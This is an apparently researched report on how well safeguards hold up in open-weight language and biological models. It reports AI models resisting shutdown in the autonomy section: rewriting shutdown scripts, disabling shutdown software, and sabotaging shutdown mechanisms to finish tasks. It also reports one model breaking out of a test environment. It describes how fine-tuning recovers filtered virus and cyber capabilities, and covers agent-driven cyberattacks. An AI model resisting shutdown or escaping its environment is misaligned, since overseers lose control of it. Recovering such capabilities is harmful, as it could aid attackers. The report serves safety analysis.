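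Token filtering also made refusals easier to teach. After refusal training, a model trained with blanks in place of the filtered tokens declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model may therefore need little knowledge of a subject to recognise requests about it. If this holds for weapons-related subjects, developers could combine refusals more easily with token filtering than with document filtering.

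After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on filtered data, Glarou and Jaggi's method takes one step that uses the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion weights, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, a factor of 20, and the advantage over filtering grew with each increase in model size. General ability barely changed, though biology suffered somewhat more than with filtering alone. By the rule of thumb above, fine-tuning a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens would still cost only about five cents.

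### Putting the knowledge where it can be cut out

Filtering depends on labels, and the model still learns from any hazardous document the filter misses. One answer is to reserve part of the model for the hazardous subject and delete that part before release. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small share of the weights in each layer. When training on documents labelled as biology, they updated only those weights. On text classified with high confidence as unrelated to biology, they switched those weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

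This method works surprisingly well even when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights have specialised, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change those weights too. In a test that treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, no more than 2% of the information in that unlabelled text leaked into the rest of the largest model. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method withstood 350 steps of fine-tuning, about as many as filtering did, and made training about 5% less efficient.

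Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. With one training run instead of several, a developer could publish the model without the first three modules and host the full version for approved users. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data in models of up to 5 billion weights. With half the labels missing, it worked much better. The remaining model understood the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. The researchers allowed the attacker only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning and expect more fine-tuning to recover some of the knowledge.

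Both methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within open models that were already trained. They added eight new experts to each layer of mixture-of-experts models and trained the models to send hazardous text to them. They then deleted the new experts and applied RMU to the hazardous knowledge that remained. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this cut the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4%, while general knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%.

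They report that the score rose only to 42.8% after 250 million tokens of general fine-tuning, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. But they did this fine-tuning with the extra experts still attached and deleted them afterwards, whereas the public would download a model with the experts already deleted. When the researchers fine-tuned that version, its score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly its score after deletion but before the RMU clean-up. Fine-tuning apparently undid the suppression but not the deletion. The fine-tuning data also left out the life sciences, so a deliberate attack would probably recover more.

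### Copying a model after unlearning

The copying experiment with English and Korean suggests another way to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then uses distillation, which trains a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learns the behaviour without inheriting the capabilities still hidden in the original's weights. Lee and colleagues found that these distilled models resisted relearning far better than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases nearly as well as models trained on filtered data.

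Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If θ stands for the weights after unlearning and N for random noise, the repair starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where β sets the size of the noise. With α at zero, nothing changes. With α and β both at one, the model starts again from random weights. Intermediate values trade resistance for computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering for 60% to 80% of the computing needed to retrain, with labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That is still a large bill for a leading model. The approach makes most sense for developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run, since they would only have to add the unlearning.

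### Filtering in released models

Many developers filter their training data for safety, but their filters do not always target weapons-related content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves more tailored filters for individual harms to future training.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose training data was screened with reused CBRN filters, are the clearest example of a leading open-weight release filtered for weapons knowledge. But outsiders can't tell how much knowledge the filters kept out just from knowing they were used. To measure that, a developer would have to train a second copy on unfiltered data, as the *Deep Ignorance* team did. For a model as large as gpt-oss-120b, this would mean paying for pretraining twice, and no developer of a leading open model appears to have published such a comparison. A cheaper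 option is to train a series of smaller models on filtered data and extrapolate, although Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse in very capable models.

GLM-5.2, one of the leading Chinese open models, gave detailed answers to CAISI's biology questions, so it shows little sign of thorough filtering. However, a filtered model can also give detailed answers that are wrong.

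## Does keeping data out also work for open models of DNA and proteins?

Filtering training data weakens open models of DNA and proteins on the excluded subjects, but researchers have restored most of the lost ability with less than $100 of computing. The missing sequences are often free to download, whereas good training text for a language model is expensive to assemble. So far, the restored abilities are limited to predicting things about viruses, which specialised public tools already do better.

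### Models trained on sequences

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, and a protein is a chain of amino acids. A biological foundation model trains on huge numbers of these sequences and learns to predict missing or following units, much as a chatbot's model does with words. Evolution tends to weed out harmful changes, so a model that predicts sequences well has learned something about which changes matter.

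The best-known example is Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion weights. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the developer's announcement, reports that Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA from more than 128,000 genomes. According to Stanford University (2025), when a user enters the start of a gene, Evo 2 completes it, sometimes with a natural sequence and sometimes with a new variant. It can also assess mutations, and in one test it distinguished harmless variants of a breast cancer gene from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy.

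Arc published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. The developers wanted to share the model quickly because it might help with research on human disease, and openness is normal in this field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. About one in five was fine-tuned from an earlier model, so modifying other people's models is a routine part of research. Only 23% came with open weights, but 46% came with their training data. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) point out that a skilled person with enough computing power can rebuild an equivalent model from its code and data.

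### Design help for experts

A chatbot can explain biology to someone who knows little about it, while a biological model mostly helps people who already know what to enter, can judge the output and have a laboratory to test it in. Biosecurity researchers used to say that chatbots "raise the floor" by helping novices and biological models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts go further.

Evo has already helped experts design working viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* say the researchers generated thousands of genomes, tested about 300 in the laboratory and got 16 working viruses. Half of these had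 picked up mutations, so natural evolution may have repaired some of the designs. Evo 2's training data included viruses of this kind.

### What Evo 2's developers left out

The developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease. Refusal training would be an awkward substitute because a DNA model receives a string of letters that doesn't show the user's purpose.

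The exclusion had the intended effect on the released model. Evo 2 predicted the excluded viruses poorly, and when prompted to write sequences for them it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. The exclusion also made the model less useful for work such as vaccine design, which needs the same knowledge.

Few developers take even this precaution. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of the models that were not leading chatbots, or about 17 models based on its percentages. About six of those had filtered training data. The evidence on how well such filters last therefore comes from very few models, mostly Evo 2.

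### Two attempts to undo it

James Black of Johns Hopkins University led one of the two 2025 tests. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, asked whether fine-tuning Evo 2 on a small amount of the excluded material would restore its ability on viruses that it had still never seen. Their first measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a sequence. For a sequence of n units it is

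exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the unit that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that guesses evenly among the four DNA letters scores 4.

Evo 2 as released had a median perplexity of 3.83 on the unseen viruses, hardly better than guessing. Fine-tuning reduced this to 3.55. Perplexity fell much further, to 2.16, on the viruses used for fine-tuning, so the model had mostly learned those particular sequences. A control copy, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, scored 3.73 on the unseen viruses. The test set held only 12 viruses, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant.

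For the other measure, which was closer to misuse, Black and colleagues tested whether the model could tell which mutations would help an unseen virus evade immunity. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the original and the control did no better than chance. A tool built for this one task scored 0.8.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a broader set of tests called BioRiskEval. They asked whether Evo 2's data filter had really removed the capabilities it targeted, and whether fine-tuning could restore them. BioRiskEval measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, ranks the effects of mutations, and predicts virulence, the severity of the disease a virus causes.

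Fine-tuning raised the average correlation between Evo 2's rankings of mutations and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This took about 29 hours on one high-end chip and brought Evo 2's performance close to that of protein models whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

Wei and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and fitted a simple formula to make predictions from the model's internal activity. This gave a correlation of 0.159, nearly as good as fine-tuning. They concluded that the dangerous knowledge may have been in the model all along, but that seems too strong. Evo 2 scored only 53% higher than a text model with no training on DNA sequences that was tested the same way, which puts the text model at about 0.10. Much of the result therefore came from the labelled examples used to fit the formula. Evo 2's activity still carried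 extra information, and its lead over the text model was larger on virulence, at 77%, but the virulence data covered only one type of virus.

### Relatives and public databases

Closely related viruses share much of their sequence, so a model can learn about a virus filtered out of its training data from that virus's relatives. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Evo 2 on the relatives of a virus but not the virus itself. After less than an hour of computing, the model predicted the withheld virus about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training.

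The effect was weaker for more distantly related viruses. When they held back a wider group of viruses, recovery was slower and incomplete, and in one of two cases much longer training brought no significant improvement. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found that filtering some viral families out of the training data for protein models had little effect on performance on the others. A filter therefore has to cover all the close relatives of whatever it is meant to block, but not all of biology.

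The availability of the data is probably the larger weakness. Scientists have deposited viral sequences in public databases for decades, and Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimates because most of it is already public.

### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

The experiments on language models and biological models measured different things, so they don't establish that filtering lasts better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* counted correct answers to questions, while the biological studies measured how well a model predicts sequences or ranks mutations, and there is no way to convert one kind of score into the other. Black and Wei also had no unfiltered version of Evo 2, so they could show that the model improved but not how much of the capability lost to filtering it had regained.

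Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison for proteins by training models of up to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The loss on viral mutations grew with model size, since the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones as they got larger, compared with 99% as much on non-viral mutations.

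Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then brought the largest model's sequence prediction back to the level of the model trained on unfiltered data. This took between 14 and 24 billion billion arithmetic operations, which cost $47 to $79. Restoring its ability to rank mutations took about a third as much computing.

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about as much computing as restoring the protein model's sequence prediction, so by that measure the protein filter was no easier to undo. The comparison is inexact because the protein model fully recovered and the language models may not have. Still, the case for expecting less from filtering in biology rests mainly on the data being public, and much less on any proven difference between the models.

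Different biological measures also don't always give consistent results. In BioRiskEval, fine-tuning sharply improved Evo 2's prediction of viral sequences but barely changed its prediction of virulence. *ViroBench* (2026), a benchmark for DNA models, found that generated sequences can look statistically likely without being biologically functional, and can be functional without looking likely. A drop in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model has become dangerous.

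### Prediction is not a working design

None of these studies showed that a modified model could design a working human virus. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call a correlation of around 0.2 far too low for reliable malicious use. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that biological foundation models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations, and that purpose-built tools beat them on specific tasks. Since some of those tools are already public, the marginal risk of a modified Evo 2 is probably low.

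The experiment with viruses that infect bacteria supports the same conclusion, since only about 5% of the tested designs worked even though the model had trained on similar viruses. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, told Science Media Centre that the risk is lower than with ordinary chatbots because the success rate is low and each design must be tested in a laboratory.

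Black and colleagues caution that although a failed medicine can hurt patients, an attacker loses little from a failed design and can try others. For a laboratory able to test 300 designs, a 5% success rate is quite good. The reassurance also depends on Evo 2 being mediocre at these tasks, and is not evidence that the filter works. Undoing the same safeguard on a much better model would matter more. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, that researchers have little sense of how quickly early signs of design ability might turn into full ability.

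### What coding agents change

Until recently, the skill needed to modify a biological model was a barrier. GovAI tested how much of that barrier remains. In March 2026 one of its authors, an AI engineer with no background in biology, spent a weekend and about $760 trying to repeat Black's experiment with a commercial coding agent. Median perplexity on unseen viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, a larger drop than Black found, though again not statistically significant.

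The agent never refused and never asked what the work was for. Black and colleagues had withheld their data as a precaution, but the agent assembled a substitute from public records. However, it failed to carry over a correction from an earlier session, which wasted a long training run, and the engineer repeatedly had to tell it to keep going.

Black, a co-author of both studies, had needed several weeks for the original work. This comparison overstates the agent's contribution, because the engineer could use code that other researchers had published in the meantime. GovAI also ran no control group, and an AI engineer is not representative of the general public. Still, the engineer did not understand some of the problems that the agent solved, which suggests that a lack of biological expertise is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of tampering, although knowing what to do with the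 resulting model still takes expertise.

RAND's tests had already shown AI agents starting to operate biological tools for their users. GovAI expects agents to help build new tools too, and argues that data may then be the main thing in short supply. It estimates that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could now cost as little as $50,000. The public data used to train it took decades and about $12 billion to produce.

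### Controlling the data or the model

If data is the bottleneck, it makes sense to guard the most sensitive data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for newly created data. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest levels cover data that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous to people. Approved researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment and take away only checked results. Officials would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a major outbreak.

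The proposal assumes that a model needs measurements of what viruses do and can't infer enough from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that their scheme would need revision if this ability generalises. The protein results are mildly encouraging, since the protein models needed data from a viral family to do well on that family.

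Carter and Butchello would control access to the models instead. They sort biological tools into four levels of risk and would fully publish only those at the lowest level. For the rest, a host would check that users are legitimate. Using a tool on the host's servers would require lighter checks than getting the weights, because the host can monitor what users do there. Hosting could also widen access for scientists who lack the hardware to run a large model. The checks could shut out legitimate researchers whose circumstances are unusual, so Carter and Butchello want the criteria to be transparent and consistently applied.

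GovAI supports both approaches but sees a weakness in relying on the second. If training is cheap and the data is public, people can eventually rebuild a restricted model without its safeguards. Evo 2's weights and the sequences its developers left out are already public, so neither proposal would do much about Evo 2. They could still matter for stronger models and for data that nobody has collected yet.

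## How do the answers differ for biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber and autonomy risks?

Removing dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model makes the most sense in biology and chemistry, where part of the danger lies in specialised facts that few honest users need. It matters less for nuclear weapons, because an attacker's main problem is getting the material. It works poorly for cyber, because attackers rely on much the same skills as ordinary programmers. Autonomy risk comes from how a model tends to behave, so there is almost no dangerous knowledge to remove. The time defenders need also varies widely between these risks.

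| Risk | What the danger depends on | Main barriers outside the model | How fast defenders can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Specialised facts and laboratory skill | Materials, equipment, practical experience | Months or longer for a new vaccine |
| Chemical | Specialised facts and general chemistry | Controlled ingredients, safe handling, delivery | Minutes to hours, at the site of the attack |
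| Radiological | Access to a strong radioactive source | Licensing, locks, radiation detectors | Hours to evacuate, much longer to clean up |
| Nuclear | Uranium or plutonium, and heavy engineering | State control of the material, enormous cost | Almost no defence after an explosion |
| Cyber | General programming skill | Well-maintained and monitored systems | Hours to years, depending on the organisation |
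| Autonomy | The model's tendencies | Limits on what an agent can access, human oversight | Seconds, if the operator is watching |

### Biology and chemistry

Facts about what makes a particular pathogen more dangerous mostly come from experiments, so a model that wasn't trained on the results can't easily work them out from general biology. These facts also make up a small share of the scientific literature. This helps explain why the models in *Deep Ignorance* could lack knowledge of hazardous biology and still keep their knowledge of other subjects.

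Filtering training data probably works less well for chemistry than for biology, because a model that knows the rules of reactions every chemistry student learns might reconstruct some of what the filter removed. How much it could reconstruct is uncertain, since the main filtering experiments on language models covered biology and medicine.

Removing material about dangerous agents hinders people who work with them for good reasons. Vaccine developers need to know how viruses evade immunity. A doctor treating a poisoned farm worker needs to know how nerve agents affect the body, because some common pesticides act in the same way. Far fewer people work in these professions than write software, and a developer could serve them through a hosted version that keeps the removed material. Students and researchers who can only afford a downloaded model would still lose access to it.

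Recent Chinese releases do not follow this logic. According to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max, marcado por salvaguardas* (2026), Alibaba filtered Qwen4-Max's training data to remove offensive cyber skills but described its CBRN protections as improvements made after the main training run. If that description is complete, Alibaba used filtering for cyber, where it is hardest to do well, and for biology relied on the kind of safeguard that is easiest to remove.

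Tencent says its Hy4 model knows a good deal of biology but is worse than some leading models at designing open-ended experiments, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*. This weakness is somewhat reassuring for now, but a weakness in general reasoning is not a safeguard, and Tencent will presumably try to fix it in the next version.

Besides a model, a would-be biological attacker needs materials and laboratory skill, which most of the novices in the 2026 laboratory trial lacked even with AI help. A chemical attacker needs ingredients that governments often control, and has to make and spread the product without being poisoned.

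Chemical and biological risks differ in what happens after an attack. A chemical agent does its damage quickly and in one place, so the response depends on the antidotes and trained staff nearby. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading while scientists work on a vaccine, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year even with huge resources. A safeguard that delays a biological attacker by a few months therefore helps defenders little unless they use the time to build stockpiles and detection systems.

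### Nuclear and radiological weapons

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes an industrial effort that only states have managed, and governments guard and account for what they have. The basic physics has been in textbooks for decades, but no private group is known to have built a bomb. An attacker with a model that explained the physics better would still need to get the material.

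A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Building one takes less skill than building a nuclear weapon, and the material is easier to get because hospitals and industry use strong radioactive sources. Written information matters even less than it does for nuclear weapons, because the idea is simple and the outcome depends largely on whether someone can steal or buy a source. Better physical security and licensing for these sources would probably reduce the risk more than any change to a language model.

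Filtering out nuclear content would also make a model less useful to reactor engineers, radiotherapy staff and the inspectors who check that countries are not building weapons. Roland and colleagues showed that a developer can put nuclear physics in a removable module, but they measured how well the model understood the subject, which is weak evidence of whether removing the module would slow a weapons programme.

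A state could still use a model for engineering calculations or to disguise its purchases of controlled equipment, but there is almost no public evidence on how much this would help. Outside researchers could hardly run the decisive tests, because the details that would reveal real uplift are secret and the law restricts who may handle them. Governments may know more, but for now the case for relying on material controls rests on how nuclear weapons are made, not on measurements of AI models.

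### Why cyber offence and defence overlap

A software flaw is a mistake that can let someone make a program do things its author never intended. Defenders and attackers both have to find the flaw and work out what triggers it. Defenders then repair it and check that the repair holds, while attackers use it to break in. The repair can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of the program shows where the mistake was.

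Ordinary coding skills also overlap with attack skills. Singh (2026) reports in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* that Alibaba added security checks to Qwen4-Max's software training so that the model would write code with fewer common flaws. Learning to avoid these flaws probably also teaches a model to find them in other people's code.

A developer can still filter out training material on how to turn a software flaw into a reliable attack or move through a network unnoticed, since most programmers never have to do either. The people who do this legitimately are mainly penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. The filtered model will be less useful to them.

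But the remaining model still codes well, which makes it a good starting point for anyone who wants to train the missing skills back in. Z.ai's jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came from later training alone, and it shows how much offensive skill a developer can get from a base model that already codes well.

### What Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot changed

Three large Chinese developers released models with reduced offensive cyber ability in the autumn of 2026. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) connects the releases to a draft government ban, published in October, on exporting AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The draft can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot announced its model about a week after the draft was published, which is hardly enough time to retrain a model of that size.

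Tencent launched Hy4 on November 4. According to Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company limited the model's cybersecurity training to finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* adds that Tencent also filtered out reverse engineering, working out how a program functions without its source code. Defenders use reverse engineering to study malicious software, so filtering it out also makes the model less useful to them.

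Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent's own security staff then tested Hy4 and saw no increase in the risk that it would help a hacker. Neither news report gives a score or a comparison with an unfiltered version, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety tests.

Tencent has already published the weights of an earlier version, *Hy4 Preview*, on several sites, according to its model card. If Tencent filtered only the finished model, an attacker could download the preview instead, losing some general ability.

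Alibaba followed on November 16 with Qwen4-Max. The company sorted training data by the purpose of the task, keeping material on detecting and repairing flaws and removing material on attacks. Its internal experts concluded that the model had become substantially better at defence and significantly safer against offensive use, but Alibaba published no figures to support those conclusions.

Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* reports that the company promised smaller versions of the series instead. Qwen4-Max provides no evidence on whether a cyber filter survives release, because Alibaba still controls every copy. That question will arise with the smaller models if Alibaba trains them on the same filtered data.

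Moonshot gave the only measurement. It removed cyber-related data from the text and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often.

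The effect is real but small for an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same hard tasks, so the filter may protect somewhat better than this estimate suggests. Moonshot also found that K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on the test, so general improvement had added more offensive skill than filtering removed.

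Moonshot described a modest aim, which was to avoid releasing weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A partial reduction in cyber capability can meet that aim. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called removing offensive training material a good balance of cost and effectiveness.

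No news account of these three models mentions a test after fine-tuning. Moonshot's comparison shows only that filtering weakened the model as the company built it. The obvious next test would be to fine-tune K3.1 Pro on hacking exercises and measure how much computing it takes to raise its score from 81.0% back to 90.5%. It might not take much, because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, and the model can learn from its own successes without anyone writing out the answers.

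### What attackers already do with open models

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI-assisted attacks had increased significantly since September. Attackers were combining penetration-testing software with cheap, efficient open models or with illegally resold access to other models, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports. They mostly found old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, and exploited no new flaws, but they found the weaknesses within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks*.

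One of these programs, ARTEX, appears in several investigations. It gives a language model tools and divides an attack among several agents. In September and October, a criminal used it to steal data from South Korean financial companies, including two banks that reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek model but also used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6. The attacker also asked Claude to find places to sell the data.

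A Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX on a larger scale, targeting more than 200 organisations in 11 days, again mostly with DeepSeek. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them, so most of the targets may not have been breached. The planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), so a low price per token matters a lot.

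People still directed these attacks. Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points, and a Google analyst quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* saw no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because of the misuse, but copies kept circulating, as copies of a withdrawn open-weight model would.

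This is much better evidence of harm than exists for any other domain, but it is weaker evidence about safeguards than it first appears. These accounts don't establish whether the attackers ran DeepSeek on their own machines or paid for a hosted service. If they used DeepSeek's own service, the company could in principle have monitored them and cut them off. The accounts also don't describe anyone removing a model's refusals, perhaps because nobody needed to. In earlier tests, open models rarely refused to carry out cyberattacks as agents.

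Stricter safeguards seem to influence which model attackers choose. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that, according to Charles Li of TeamT5, Chinese hackers would like to use Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get past. Better refusals in DeepSeek's models might therefore deter some attackers, at least until copies with the refusals removed became easy to find.

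### How quickly defenders can close the gap

In cyber, unlike in biology, defenders can remove the weakness itself before an attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The current lag gives them roughly four to seven months, so even a safeguard that only delays attackers could be worth having.

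Many organisations will not use the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. But energy companies and other critical services still run old systems that were not designed to be connected to the internet. Software updates also don't stop attackers from logging in with stolen passwords. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

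Open models help with some of this. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A company can do that without sending its code to anyone else. The argument is strongest for a model that finds flaws well but exploits them less well, which Moonshot says it was trying to build. But K3.1 Pro's score of 81.0% suggests that the two abilities are still far from separate.

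### Autonomy: a tendency with no subject to remove

A safeguard against autonomy risk is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as accepting shutdown. Developers have no separate body of dangerous knowledge to remove, because an agent that manages a server has to know how to stop a program and edit a file, and it could use the same knowledge to disable its own off switch. A developer could filter stories about AI systems that resist control out of the training data, but an agent may still resist simply because it is trying to finish its task.

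In late November 2026, news outlets reported that Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, had tested this in DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, and the model showed only limited ability to copy itself or deceive people, according to ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג*. But it sometimes resisted being shut down, trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with filters running, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

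For an open-weight model, 40% is the more relevant figure, because the provider's filters do not come with the download. The news reports don't explain how the filters lowered the rate. They may have blocked the model's commands, which would prevent the act without changing the model's tendency to resist. The reports also omit the number of trials and the exact instructions, so the 40% can't be used to estimate how often the model would resist in normal use. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure tamper resistance either, because it comes from turning the filters on and off, not from changing the weights.

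Instructions can affect a model's behaviour even more than filters. Fangcun AI separately tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, through the company's public service. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly told to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it could behave better or worse elsewhere.

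Closed models have the same problem. In more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is where many operators would put it.

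With autonomy risks, the person who holds the weights usually has different aims than in the other domains. A terrorist wants to remove refusals, but most people who run an agent want to be able to stop it. They have no reason to remove the safeguard and good reason to add their own, such as denying the agent permission to edit the software that shuts it down. Accidental damage to the safeguard is therefore probably a greater worry than deliberate removal. A company that fine-tunes an open model to finish long tasks no matter what might make it less likely to stop when instructed, much as harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, though the shutdown tests did not cover this.

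These outside controls can also fail. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. An agent that is good at hacking can get around restrictions that would stop a less skilled one, so as cyber ability improves, autonomy risk also becomes harder to contain. Some operators will not want control. A criminal who leaves an agent running on stolen machines, for example, may not care whether anyone can switch it off, and the developer cannot correct that copy.

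## How can developers test a model that anyone may later modify?

Before releasing a model, a developer can fine-tune a private copy to be as dangerous as possible, and consider both that copy and the version it plans to publish when deciding whether to go ahead. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025, and few other developers have reported anything similar. Such a test can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. Developers also compare the result with models that are already public. If they rely on that comparison alone, a series of releases that each look harmless can add up to a large increase in risk.

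### Judging the worst version

Developers of open models have usually reported how often the finished model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. All five researchers worked at OpenAI, and the company's model card for gpt-oss also adopts the principle that tests of an open model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it.

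A company that hosts a model can evaluate it as customers will use it, with refusals and filters on. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open model has to estimate the most capability a well-resourced group could get from the weights. They conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one.

The logic of these tests is one-sided. Suppose a developer tries modifications a₁ to aₙ and measures the dangerous capability C that each produces. The true worst case covers every possible modification, including those nobody has tried, so

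C(worst) ≥ the largest of C(a₁), …, C(aₙ).

Tests can prove that someone can make the model dangerous, but a low score proves only that these attempts failed. The computer scientist David Krueger made the same point about AI tests in general to the Canadian House of Commons (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Zhang adds that Anthropic, after extensive testing in February 2026, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

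A low score is more trustworthy the closer the testers' attempts come to what a real attacker could do. Zhang therefore wants developers to describe the attacker before they start testing, much as medical researchers register a trial plan. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without it, readers could assume that a reassuring result for a lone amateur also applies to a state laboratory.

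### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

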